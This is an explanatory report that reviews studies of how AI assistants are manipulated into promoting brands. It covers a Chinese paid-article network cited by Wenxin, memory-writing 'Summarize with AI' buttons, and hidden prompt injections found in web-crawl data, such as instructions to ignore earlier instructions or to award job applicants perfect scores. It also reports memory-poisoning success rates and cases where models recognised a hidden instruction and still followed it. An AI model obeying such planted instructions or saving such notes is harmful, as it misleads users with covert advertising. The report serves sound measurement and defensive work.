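The articles don't seem to be meant for human readers, at least on Bilibili, where the median network account has nine followers, compared with 913 for the few genuine news outlets the researchers found. One account with a news-style name has placed 915 articles for 44 clients and has three followers. But on Baijiahao the median network account has thousands of followers, so a small following doesn't reliably indicate paid content.

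Most of the Bilibili accounts seem to exist to publish placements. Outside the car segment, 68% of accounts published a placement as their first article. Between placements, they repost news and company announcements, which makes them look like trade publications. The researchers analyzed the car segment separately because its accounts mainly repost manufacturers' press releases.

The promoted products are mostly ordinary. Among placements for the smaller brands that the researchers could identify, 36% promoted consumer goods, 17% health products, 14% financial services, 13% beauty products and 13% education. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam mostly found gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. So few placements have an identifiable client that this breakdown covers only a small part of the network's output.

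Ordinary products can still be promoted with harmful claims. One page that an assistant cited ranked brands of quercetin, a plant compound sold as a supplement, and put the promoted brand first, claiming an 87% lead in "lung-clearing effect". Another advised patients with fatty liver to choose a brand with clear clinical data, named the client's brand as an example and told them to keep taking it.

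Both pages were listicles, which have become the network's main format. On the Bilibili accounts outside the car segment, listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Among the 211 accounts active in both years, the median listicle share rose only from 7% to 10%. Most of the increase came from new accounts, which produced half of the 2025 placements, 79% of them listicles. The change came while Chinese assistants were adding web search, which suggests that vendors were writing for the assistants, although the timing alone can't prove it.

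The titles fit the way assistants search. In 2026, 63% of the listicle titles stated how many items were ranked, and 51% included the year. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT adds the current year to many of its own queries, so titles that include the year should match better. Vendors also reuse titles heavily. The most common template, for a top ten of anti-wrinkle skincare, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts.

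### Which assistants cite the articles

The researchers built a second tool, GEOProbe, which asks AI assistants the questions that the articles target and checks where the cited pages came from. A pilot from 13 to 24 October 2026 used ten questions, such as which brand of liver pills is good and which stock-advice firms are reliable. The researchers normally asked nine assistants each question three times, and they collected 254 answers.

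Five of the assistants were Chinese: Baidu's Wenxin, Tencent's Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Metaso and 360 AI Search. The researchers used these through their websites, and reached ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode through software interfaces. The ChatGPT models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and the Gemini model was 2.5 Flash, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest versions of either behave. The study left out ByteDance's popular assistant Doubao because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

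A cited page may be a placement, a copy of one or an honest article about the same brand, and the researchers can't always tell which. They therefore counted matches at three levels:

- **Strict:** an account in the network published the page.
- **Extended:** the page meets the strict test, names a network account in its byline, or has the same title as a network article for the same client, or a very similar one. This catches copies on other websites.
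- **Broad:** the page meets the extended test or mentions the client anywhere in its title or text. This also counts genuine coverage.

Of the 1,580 different pages cited for the nine product and service questions, 4.5% met the strict test, 7.2% the extended test and 20% the broad test. After the researchers removed genuine news outlets and false matches, the strict figure fell to 3.9% and the extended figure to 5.8%. They analyzed the tenth question, about GEO vendors, separately because it has no single client.

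The averages hide large differences between assistants.

| Assistant | Cited pages | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 338 | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 76 | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 164 | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 134 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao | 439 | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 178 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 76 | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 160 | 2% | 3% | 13% |
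| DeepSeek | 108 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, cited about 61 of the roughly 71 pages that met the strict test. About 1% of the pages cited by the other eight assistants together met it, so the overall figure of 4.5% mainly reflects Wenxin's citations.

The evidence doesn't show that ChatGPT cites the network's articles, although Tang and colleagues conclude that every assistant they tested does. None of the 134 pages ChatGPT cited met the strict or extended test, and the 16% that met the broad test may all be genuine articles that mention a client.

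Baidu often cites its own platforms, which probably explains much of Wenxin's result. Wenxin took 27% of its pilot citations from Baijiahao, where the network has more than a thousand accounts. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, found a similar preference in the AI summaries above Baidu's search results. They sampled 500 real search queries, translated them into Chinese and ran them on Baidu and Google between 20 June and 10 July 2026. The sites that Baidu listed most often included its own encyclopedia, its question-and-answer service and Baijiahao. A single site accounted for 27.1% of the source listings on Baidu, compared with 6.6% on Google for the same Chinese queries.

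Li and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every site appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few sites account for nearly all appearances. It was 0.895 for Baidu and 0.500 for Google. They ran the searches from Milan, mostly with general-knowledge questions, and did not assess the quality of the sources. But they used a different Baidu product and different questions from Tang and colleagues, so the agreement between the two studies is fairly convincing.

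Owning a platform doesn't always have this effect. Qihoo 360 runs both 360 AI Search and 360kuai, but none of the nine assistants cited 360kuai. Apart from Baidu and Metaso, the other assistants reached the network mostly through copies of its articles on news portals and similar websites.

In a second audit, *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 160,860 citations from Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen, collected in June and July 2026 with 614 questions. They work for a Beijing company and gathered the data with Aidso, a commercial tool for monitoring AI search, so they have a stake in the subject. DeepSeek drew on the widest range of sites, and its top domain supplied only about 5% of its citations. It also had the lowest broad share in the GEOHunter pilot. In Doubao's app, one domain supplied 28.6% of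 the citations, which they attribute to Doubao's close ties with Douyin, the video platform that ByteDance also owns. Doubao may therefore be as exposed to placements on Douyin as Wenxin is to those on Baijiahao, but neither team tested this.

Zhen and colleagues also found that an assistant's app and website can use quite different sources. For Yuanbao, only about 30% of the domains cited for a typical question appeared in both. Tang and colleagues tested the Chinese assistants only through their websites, so people who use the apps may see the network's articles cited more or less often.

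These shares apply only to topics the network targeted, and Tang and colleagues based the wording of their questions on the titles of its articles. The network's share of cited pages would presumably be much lower across everything people ask in Chinese.

### Do answers name the paying clients?

Clients pay to be named, and a citation is of little use to them if the user never opens it. To measure how often assistants named clients, the researchers ran a larger test, which they call a census, on 25 October 2026, covering 14 clients with long-running campaigns. They asked one question about each client's type of product, three times on each of eight assistants, and got 334 usable answers. They excluded Metaso because it returned too few usable answers. For comparison, they also counted how often the answers named a leading brand in the same category that was not part of the network.

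The answers named the client in 52% of cases and the category leader in 68%, but a different selection of 14 questions could easily have changed these averages. In five categories, such as exam preparation and home storage devices, answers named the client at least 79% of the time. In four others, including cat food and air conditioners, they did so at most 17% of the time. The 16-point gap would have a margin of error of about seven points if all the answers were independent, but the results varied too much by question for us to be confident that the leaders were ahead.

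Tang and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly drawing random sets of questions from the 14, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap each time. The resulting 95% interval runs from 37 points behind the leaders to 7 points ahead. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, and 14 questions are too few to tell whether the clients do as well as the leaders.

The 52% also does not show that the articles worked. The leading brands are well known, and assistants might name them for their popularity alone. The study has no figures for the clients before their campaigns or for similar small brands that bought no articles.

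Clients with more placements did not appear more often, although we might expect them to if placements were effective. Across the 14 clients, the rank correlation between the number of placements in the past year and the naming rate was −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All 14 had published a lot, so this test only compared heavy users with each other. The researchers therefore tested 40 more clients with widely varying numbers of placements, using three assistants, and found a correlation of almost exactly zero.

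One possible reason is that a few well-placed articles are enough and the rest add nothing. Another is that clients in difficult categories buy more articles because they are struggling to appear, which would hide a real effect. Tang and colleagues say their data can't explain why some categories are so much more receptive than others.

Zhen and colleagues found that answers named 8.3% of the brands that appeared in the pages they cited. The share rose from 2.1% for brands that appeared in a single cited page to 59.9% for those in 11 or more. This doesn't contradict the previous finding, because they counted only pages that the assistant cited for that particular answer. A client may have published a thousand articles, very few of which an assistant retrieves for a given question. In the GEOHunter pilot, answers named the client 59% of the time if at least one cited page mentioned it, and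 15% of the time otherwise. Together, the studies suggest that the number of pages about a brand that reach a particular answer matters, and that publishing more articles doesn't reliably increase that number. Both patterns are correlations, and a brand that many pages mention may simply be popular.

The vendors' own evidence is weaker still, because assistants answer inconsistently. Wang told Beijing Youth Daily that vendors ask an assistant a question before and after a campaign, and regard the job as basically done if the brand appears only in the second answer. In 29% of cases in the census, an assistant asked the same question three times named the client in some answers but not others. At that rate, a brand missing from one answer has roughly a one-in-five chance of appearing in the next, even if nobody publishes anything in between. A vendor who tries several assistants and wordings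 could nearly always find a success to show the client.

When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were best, 21 of 25 answers named at least one of the network's clients, and 17 named the same one. Independent reviews of GEO vendors are probably scarce, so this question may be close to a data void.

### From a bicycle article to an AI answer

The clearest example of a repeated claim comes from a client that makes bicycles. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements that named the company. Many of the placements described a traditional hierarchy of bicycle brands, "one king and four queens", with the company as king. On Bilibili, 107 accounts put the phrase in the titles of 254 articles.

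The researchers found the hierarchy in an article by a network account on Baijiahao. They also found it in an article on PCauto, a website they had not searched for network accounts. The two articles share a passage of 2,630 characters. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. One of the two cited both articles, and the other cited only the PCauto article.

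A user who checked the sources would have found that they supported the claim, which might even have looked well established because two websites appeared to agree on it. A fact-check that only compares an answer with its cited pages would also pass the answer. The long shared passage shows that the two articles are not independent, but it doesn't show which came first or which supplied Wenxin's wording.

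Other assistants answered the same question differently. Gemini repeated the claim and cited a network article on Bilibili. Google's AI Overview named an established rival as the king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. If the AI Overview was right, the campaign may have put the client's name into an existing saying. Tang and colleagues traced individual cases like this one and did not calculate how often assistants repeat the network's claims.

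Planted articles had less effect where an official record existed. The researchers collected 50 more answers to questions about whether one of two named clients, a stock-advice firm and a maker of face masks, was reliable. Of these answers, 18% cited a network article defending the client. Even so, 19 of the 25 answers about the stock-advice firm mentioned that regulators had penalized it. Someone who asked more generally for a good stock-advice firm might not have learned of the penalty, and the network's articles target that kind of question.

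### The regulators' campaign and the network's response

China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable as advertising, and 2024 guidance applies this to unlabeled online articles that promote products. On that basis, an unlabeled paid article is covert advertising even if everything in it is true.

GEO itself is not illegal. The competition-law scholars Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026) wrote in the business newspaper Yicai that companies may publish accurate information to improve their chances of being recommended, but may not invent rankings, scores or expert reviews. They argue that regulators can punish a false ranking without proving that any assistant repeated it. But to show that someone had interfered with an AI system, regulators would need publishing records and repeated tests over time, because a single AI answer proves very little.

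Enforcement increased after the consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April. The first phase covered AI data poisoning, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). The regulator counts malicious marketing through GEO as a form of data poisoning. In its July bulletin, it said it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over six million pieces of content. These totals also include many other offenses, such as missing labels on AI-generated content, so they don't show how much of the enforcement was against planted articles.

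The titles of the network's articles changed over the same months. The share of Bilibili placements titled as rankings, again leaving out the car segment, fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share titled as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The broadcast had used ranked lists as its example of manipulation, so vendors may have wanted to avoid resembling it. Clients may also have started asking for something different. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast, so there is no sign that the business shrank.

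The bicycle maker's campaign changed more abruptly. From March to August, 87 of its 118 placements were still rankings, but in the first days of September, 71 of 80 placements took other forms. Many claimed to correct misleading rankings or AI answers and then presented the client's "real" standing. The Medium article in the paperweight experiment took the same approach.

Tang and colleagues note that the switch coincided with the regulator's second bulletin, which they say named malicious GEO marketing. But the text that Xinhua carried on 2 September, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), mentions neither GEO nor data poisoning. It covers offenses such as fake disaster footage, impersonation and content that harms children, and its closest case involves software that runs fake accounts. This makes the bulletin a less likely cause of the switch, although the wider campaign may have played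 a part.

Regulators have since punished at least one vendor. In October, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO company 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for mass-producing false rankings, according to IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). Pentzek reported in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026) that the industry now also has voluntary standards for how vendors measure results, write contracts, set prices and deal with manipulation.

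AI companies could also filter out the articles themselves. On 17 October, DeepSeek opened its search service to outside developers and said that it screens out GEO manipulation. Xunkong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, points out that announcing a filter doesn't mean it can recognize every attempt. The network has already changed its titles, and a filter trained on ranked lists would miss articles that claim to debunk such lists.

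Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts instead, because copied titles and synchronized posting continued after the formats changed. They also suggest that assistants should treat pages from one coordinated group as a single source. In the bicycle case, Wenxin's two apparent sources for the hierarchy would then have counted as one. The researchers did not test either measure, and vendors could respond by varying their titles and spacing out their posts.

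## Hidden instructions that tell assistants to recommend a company

Some companies give assistants direct instructions in places where customers are unlikely to look, instead of paying for articles. In 2026, Microsoft counted such instructions in links, and a team of security researchers searched more than a billion web addresses for them. Both counted only attempts, and the evidence on how often these succeed comes from separate, more artificial tests.

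### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites now have a button labeled "Summarize with AI" or "Ask AI". The button links to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and the link's address contains a prompt. Clicking the button opens the assistant in the user's account with the prompt already in the input box, and some assistants run it immediately. Most of these prompts are harmless, but in February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies were adding a second request, for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

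If the assistant complies, someone who only wanted a summary ends up with a saved note that can bias later answers. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, an average of about 26 each, so a user who checked the list might still overlook one extra entry.

An instruction in a link reaches the assistant as the user's own message, unlike one hidden in a web page. An assistant trained to ignore commands in web pages may therefore still follow a command in a link, because the user seems to have typed it.

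The prompts Microsoft found all came from real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Most asked the assistant to treat a company as an authority on its subject or to cite it in future. An event-planning service wanted to be remembered as the leading platform in its field, and a financial blog wanted to be the preferred source on cryptocurrency. The most aggressive prompts told the assistant to remember whole passages of marketing copy, including lists of product features. Several of the prompts came from health and finance websites, where biased advice could do real damage, and one came from a security company.

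*Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, June 2025) openly promoted such buttons to marketers under the name CiteMET. Microsoft later found a free software package of the same name that supplies the code, as well as website plugins that add the buttons automatically. Some website owners may therefore have installed a button without reading the prompt inside it.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

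Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Some retellings confuse the number of prompts with the number of companies. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, gives "over 50 companies" instead of 31.

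Neither number measures how common the practice is. Microsoft did not publish how many links it examined, how many emails contained each prompt or how many people clicked. A prompt that went to ten people counts the same as one that went to ten million. The buttons appear mainly on websites, and the researchers would have missed any company that never put its links in an email, so the count of 31 companies is best treated as a minimum. Microsoft sells the email-security product it recommends for finding these links, but that is no reason to doubt the count.

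The practice continued after the report. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* describes two examples from an audit of live websites in summer 2026. One company, which sells software for managing user consent, had put summary buttons across its blog that sent the assistant a request to mark the site as a source of expertise. The other, which sells web security software, invited readers of pages comparing it with competitors to get a second opinion from an AI. The button sent the assistant instructions to base its summary only on the company's own page and to save the company as a trusted source. Reflectiz sells software that detects such links and does not say how many websites it checked.

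Reflectiz distinguishes these buttons from links that contain only a flattering question, such as how a payment company makes transfers so fast. The distinction seems sensible because users can see the question and it affects one answer, while a saved note may affect many later answers.

### Whether a saved note changes the answer

Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website. After the button was clicked, the assistant's saved memories listed the website as a trusted source. Microsoft gave no success rate for the real prompts. It reported that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported problems in its own assistant, Copilot. In an informal and undated test, a developer who publishes as giriaryan694-a11y found that Grok and Mistral's assistant still ran pre-filled prompts without a warning. This is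 weak evidence, but it is consistent with the differences between assistants that Microsoft reported.

A button changes a recommendation only if the assistant saves the note, the software retrieves it in a relevant later chat, and the note influences the answer. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these steps in May 2026 with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The instructions in these tests were in documents that the user shared with the assistant, not in links.

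How often the models saved a false note depended heavily on the model and on how much the instruction had been refined. When the models managed their own memory, a simple attempt to plant a preference or belief worked less than 5% of the time on the GPT and Claude models, but 62% to 79% on the other three. Wording refined through automated trial and error worked 64% of the time on Claude and at least 89% on the rest. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to achieve.

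A saved note mattered mainly when the user later asked about something related. A separate program that selected relevant memories retrieved the false note in 90% to 95% of related conversations and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. When the note was retrieved in a related conversation, it affected the model's behavior in 42% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. A note about a mattress company would therefore have little effect until the user asked about mattresses.

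The researchers also tried some of their instructions on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results show that the problem exists in real products, but they are not general success rates, because the researchers used only instructions that had already worked in the laboratory.

These figures are hard to convert into a success rate for the buttons. The companies' requests were plainly worded, more like the simple attempts than the refined ones. But a button's prompt appears to come from the user, which may make an assistant more likely to save the note. That could also weaken one defense that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, which told the model not to save memories because of instructions in outside documents. The best version of this defense cut the success rate to nearly zero on most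 models, though refined wording adapted to the defense brought it back to 65% on Kimi.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) provides the best evidence on the last step for newer models. In early October 2026, Hagar gave six models questions about the US midterm elections, each with ten fixed search results. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In some runs, the model also received a one-sentence memory that the user liked to read a certain publisher. Across the six models, this raised the publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited pages by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the models were responding to the memory's content, not just its presence.

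The effect was especially clear in the OpenAI models, which cited about three sources per answer. When the note named a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Luna cited it among the first three sources in 58% of answers, up from 8%. The Claude models already cited six or seven of the ten sources, so the note mostly moved the favored publisher higher in the answer.

A company that got an assistant to save a similar note might see a comparable benefit, but Hagar tested news sources, not products, and the favored publisher was always among the search results. The experiment also used only five questions, and Hagar's margins of error, around four or five points either way, don't account for how the result might vary with different questions. The result held up when Hagar left out each question in turn.

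Memory systems have also changed since Microsoft's report. On June 4, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would no longer rely mainly on a list of saved memories, according to Glasp. A background process now keeps an updated summary of what it learns about the user from past conversations. This process might discard a request that the user never repeated, or it might absorb the request without leaving a separate entry for the user to delete. Apparently no one has published a test of whether clicking a sample of real buttons changes the assistant's recommendations, under either the old system or the new one.

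### Searching 1.2 billion web addresses

Companies can also put instructions in their web pages for AI systems to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) reports the largest count of these instructions. The researchers processed 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

They gathered known attack phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, from research papers and industry reports. They expanded the list to 3,963 phrases by swapping in synonyms, then searched every page for all of them. To find pages that Common Crawl had missed, they also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers.

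The search produced 31,206 matches, and the researchers confirmed 15,387 of them, on 11,722 pages, as real instructions to AI systems. Most of the rest were things like tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers reached a verdict on every match without reading each one separately. They accepted all matches in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, because such phrases have hardly any other reason to appear there. They judged many of the others in groups of similar matches, with one verdict per group.

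Only the Common Crawl results can show how common the instructions are. Censys and Shodan returned pages because they contained the phrases, so there is no total to compare them with. In Common Crawl, the researchers confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, which gives

9,676 ÷ 1,200 million ≈ 8.1 pages per million addresses,

or about one page in 124,000. Those pages were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), or about 11.5 per million. The paper's abstract gives a combined total of confirmed pages next to the 1.2 billion addresses, which makes it easy to divide the wrong numbers. For pages, the resulting error is small. For hosts, using the combined total of 2,042 would give 82 per million, about seven times too high.

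### Why pages and hosts give different pictures

A count of pages can exaggerate how many people are involved, because a website owner can add an instruction to the headers of thousands of pages with a single setting. In Common Crawl, website operators were responsible for 81% of the instructions, which were on 7,491 pages but only 179 hosts. For these, the number of hosts gives a better idea of how many people chose to add them.

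In job advertisements and marketplace listings, by contrast, the researchers found 2,058 pages with instructions on just 25 hosts. Each page could be the work of a different person, so counting hosts could miss nearly all of the people responsible.

A few repeated texts also strongly affect the totals. Half of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data had nearly identical instructions for the AI to repeat a fixed piece of text endlessly, which had nothing to do with promotion.

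In the combined counts, most of the other instructions weren't promotional either. An instruction can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim of the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
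| Override earlier instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Improve a reputation or promote something | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

About 10% of the instructions (1,521) tried to improve a reputation or promote something. Of these, 1,040 promoted content or products and 502 asked for a positive review, with some overlap. The total includes 542 that told the AI to treat a page as the authority on its subject and cite it, much like the prompts in Microsoft's links. These 542 came from only two hosts, so more than a third of the promotional instructions may reflect the decisions of two website owners. Job applicants contributed 48 instructions, some of which told AI systems that screen candidates to give a perfect score.

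Khodayari and colleagues did not publish a separate Common Crawl count for promotional instructions. Even if all 1,257 promotional pages had come from Common Crawl, they would amount to about one page per million addresses. The share of AI answers affected could differ, because assistants don't choose pages at random. Instructions of all kinds were rarer on the most popular websites, which would reduce users' exposure, but they were relatively common on some shopping and job websites.

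### Where the instructions are hidden

About 70% of the instructions were in places that a normal visitor would never see. Just over half of all the instructions (7,887) were in HTTP headers, which browsers don't display. Another 1,996 were in structured data, a machine-readable page description that website owners often write for search engines. Some were in comments in a page's code.

The remaining 4,608 instructions were in the ordinary content of pages. When the researchers opened these pages in January 2026, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. Most of the others had disappeared. The most common ways of hiding the instructions were to give the text nearly the same color as its background, cover it with another element or place it outside the visible part of the page. Tiny type was also common.

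The researchers may have defined "hidden" a little too broadly. They counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, but many people can read text with somewhat lower contrast. This shouldn't affect the overall results much, since the headers, comments and structured data are invisible at any threshold.

Hiding an instruction from people can also hide it from assistants. Many systems extract a page's readable text before passing it to the model, which discards the headers. An instruction in a header can work only if the software gives the model the server's full response.

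Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Among the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. This figure overstates how long instructions usually last because it covers only those still online in October 2025. By January, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page content had gone, although some websites may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page.

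### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They randomly selected 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarize four versions of every page. They checked all 5,200 results by hand.

| Version of the page | Model obeyed the instruction | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
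| Structured snapshot from a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models were most likely to follow the hidden instructions when they received plain text, probably because it lacks the code that shows that a passage is hidden or out of place. The other versions keep some of that structure, and their rates were between 0.2% and 1.1%. Many of the runs with HTML code and full responses failed because the pages were too long for the model. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate for HTML code only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so the failures explain little of the difference from plain text.

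The study's highest figure, 8% on plain text, is an average for the three smallest models: LFM-2 2.6B, Qwen3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The plain-text rates were between 2.4% and 3.4% for the medium-sized models (Mistral Small 24B, Step-3.5-Flash and three versions of Qwen3.5) and the large ones (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B). Two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, together followed the hidden instructions in five of 800 runs across all four versions. The researchers tested no Claude or Gemini models, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with newer models.

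The closed models pointed out the hidden instruction in 25% of their runs, compared with 5% for the small models. In six runs, a model recognized the instruction but followed it anyway.

These rates are a poor guide to how often promotional instructions work, because the 100 instructions had various aims and the study gives no separate rate for promotional ones. It is also much harder to tell that a summary has become slightly more favorable to a company than that a model has obeyed a command to print random numbers. The researchers counted a run as successful if the model followed the instruction *instead of* summarizing the page, so they may have missed cases where a promotional instruction succeeded within a good summary. On the other hand, a page has far more influence when it is summarized alone than it would have in a shopping answer based on 20 or 30 pages.

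### What a keyword search misses

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The phrases they searched for would miss most instructions in languages other than English, as well as disguised wording and text inside images. Common Crawl includes little content that requires a login, and a website could also hide an instruction from the crawler by showing it only to AI systems.

Promotional instructions are probably easier to miss than disruptive ones. The researchers found that 99% of the instructions tried to override the AI's existing task, but they had searched largely for phrases that do this. A polite note asking AI assistants to mention a certain hotel might contain none of the 3,963 phrases. The search would probably also have missed the prompts in Microsoft's report, which mostly asked for a summary and a saved note without telling the assistant to ignore anything. It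 also would not find ordinary promotional articles like those of the Chinese network, because they contain no instructions.

Google published a similar scan in the same month. Its researchers also used Common Crawl, but they had Gemini judge whether the suspicious text belonged on the pages that matched their phrases, and people then reviewed the results. These checks can remove false matches but can't recover instructions that didn't match the phrases.

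The two studies found much the same kinds of instruction. Google's researchers saw attempts to get assistants to promote one business over others, at least one of which seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. They also found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away and a small number of attempts to steal data. Some website owners asked AI systems to add useful context to a summary, a category with no real equivalent in the other study. Google considers this harmless, but a company could use the same method to add a sales pitch.

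Google gave no counts for any category, so its scan cannot confirm the figure of eight pages per million. It reported a 32% increase between November 2025 and February 2026 in malicious instructions, a category that covers attempts to steal data or damage computers but not promotion. Without counts, we can't tell whether that means a few dozen more cases or thousands. The security firm Forcepoint published its own real-world examples in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google's scan nor the one by Khodayari and colleagues shows whether promotional instructions are becoming more common.

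## Pages written to be cited by AI: estimates for Google and Gemini

A keyword search can find hidden instructions, but it can't detect most generative engine optimization. A company might add statistics, quotations and reader questions to a page in the hope that AI assistants will cite it, and the result can look like any other article. In August 2026, Chu and colleagues published a detector that tries to recognize optimized pages from their text alone. It flagged 8.9% of the pages that Google and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real search queries.

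That figure includes honest optimization, so it isn't a rate of false or planted content. It also depends heavily on the detector's error rate, which is harder to establish than a reader might assume from the figure.

### Training a detector

Outsiders usually can't tell whether the owner of a live page optimized it for AI, so Chu and colleagues made their own examples. Their benchmark contains 3,200 texts that answer 400 questions about health, finance, technology and travel. For each question, they took a web page from before October 2022, when neither ChatGPT nor the term GEO existed. They had one language model polish the page's grammar and phrasing, and had a model write a new article from a summary of the page. The original pages, polished versions and new articles make up the 1,200 unoptimized examples.

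The other 2,000 come from eight kinds of optimization, which the researchers applied to the human-written pages and the AI-written articles. One kind combines up to 13 common strategies, such as adding citations, statistics and search keywords. Another follows rules learned from the preferences of AI search tools. A third inserts claims of authority or direct instructions to prefer the page, a fourth plans the text around four types of reader, and a fifth has a model criticize and revise its own rewrite. Two more are stealthier versions of the first two. For the last kind, two people optimized the text by hand.

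Language models did nearly all the rest of the rewriting, so most of the optimized texts contain AI wording. A detector can therefore do well by recognizing AI writing, without detecting optimization.

To see how well, we need the score that Chu and colleagues use. Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that really are optimized, and recall (R) is the share of optimized texts that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

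F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect detector scores 1. Of the 962 texts in the test set, 602 were optimized, so a detector that flagged every text would still score 0.770.

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing that was not designed to find GEO, scored 0.876, while the best existing method the researchers tried scored 0.880. But Pangram's published error rates imply that it flagged 97 of the 120 unoptimized AI-written texts, compared with 10 of the 240 unoptimized texts of human origin. Some general-purpose models instead missed most of the optimized texts. When the researchers simply asked Gemini 3.5 Flash whether a text was optimized, it caught two of the 54 that people had optimized by hand.

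Chu and colleagues reduced this problem by training on pairs of texts. The detector gives each text a score, s, which should be higher for optimized texts. During training, it incurs a penalty of

max(0, 2 − [s(optimized) − s(original)])

unless optimizing a text raises its score by at least 2. It incurs a second penalty of

|s(polished) − s(original)|

if AI polishing changes the score in either direction. Both texts in a pair have the same original author, so recognizing that author doesn't help to reduce either penalty.

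With this method, the F1 of a detector based on ModernBERT, a small language model, rose from 0.862 to 0.944. The detector caught 552 of the 602 optimized texts, up from 483, and wrongly flagged 16 of the 360 others, down from 36. It still relies on the shortcut, but less than before. It wrongly flagged 14 of the 120 AI-written texts (11.7%), compared with 0.8% of texts of human origin.

Halving the weight of the second penalty narrowed this gap from 10.8 percentage points to 2.5, though F1 fell to 0.931. The researchers used the version with the higher F1. The version with the halved weight might have been better for estimating how common optimization is, because false alarms matter more when most pages are not optimized.

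### What the detector flagged

The 1,000 queries came from a public collection of real searches. Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, had already collected the links that Google's ordinary results and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned for these queries. Gemini found sources through Google Search ("Gemini-grounded search"). Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with newer models.

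Chu and colleagues fetched the linked pages between 28 and 31 July 2026 and got usable text from 10,095 of 13,985 addresses. For more than half of the missing pages, the site refused the request. Sites that refuse automated requests may well differ from the rest, so including the missing pages could raise or lower the estimate.

| Pages | Usable | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 5,421 | 441 | 8.14% |
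| Gemini-grounded search | 6,590 | 599 | 9.09% |
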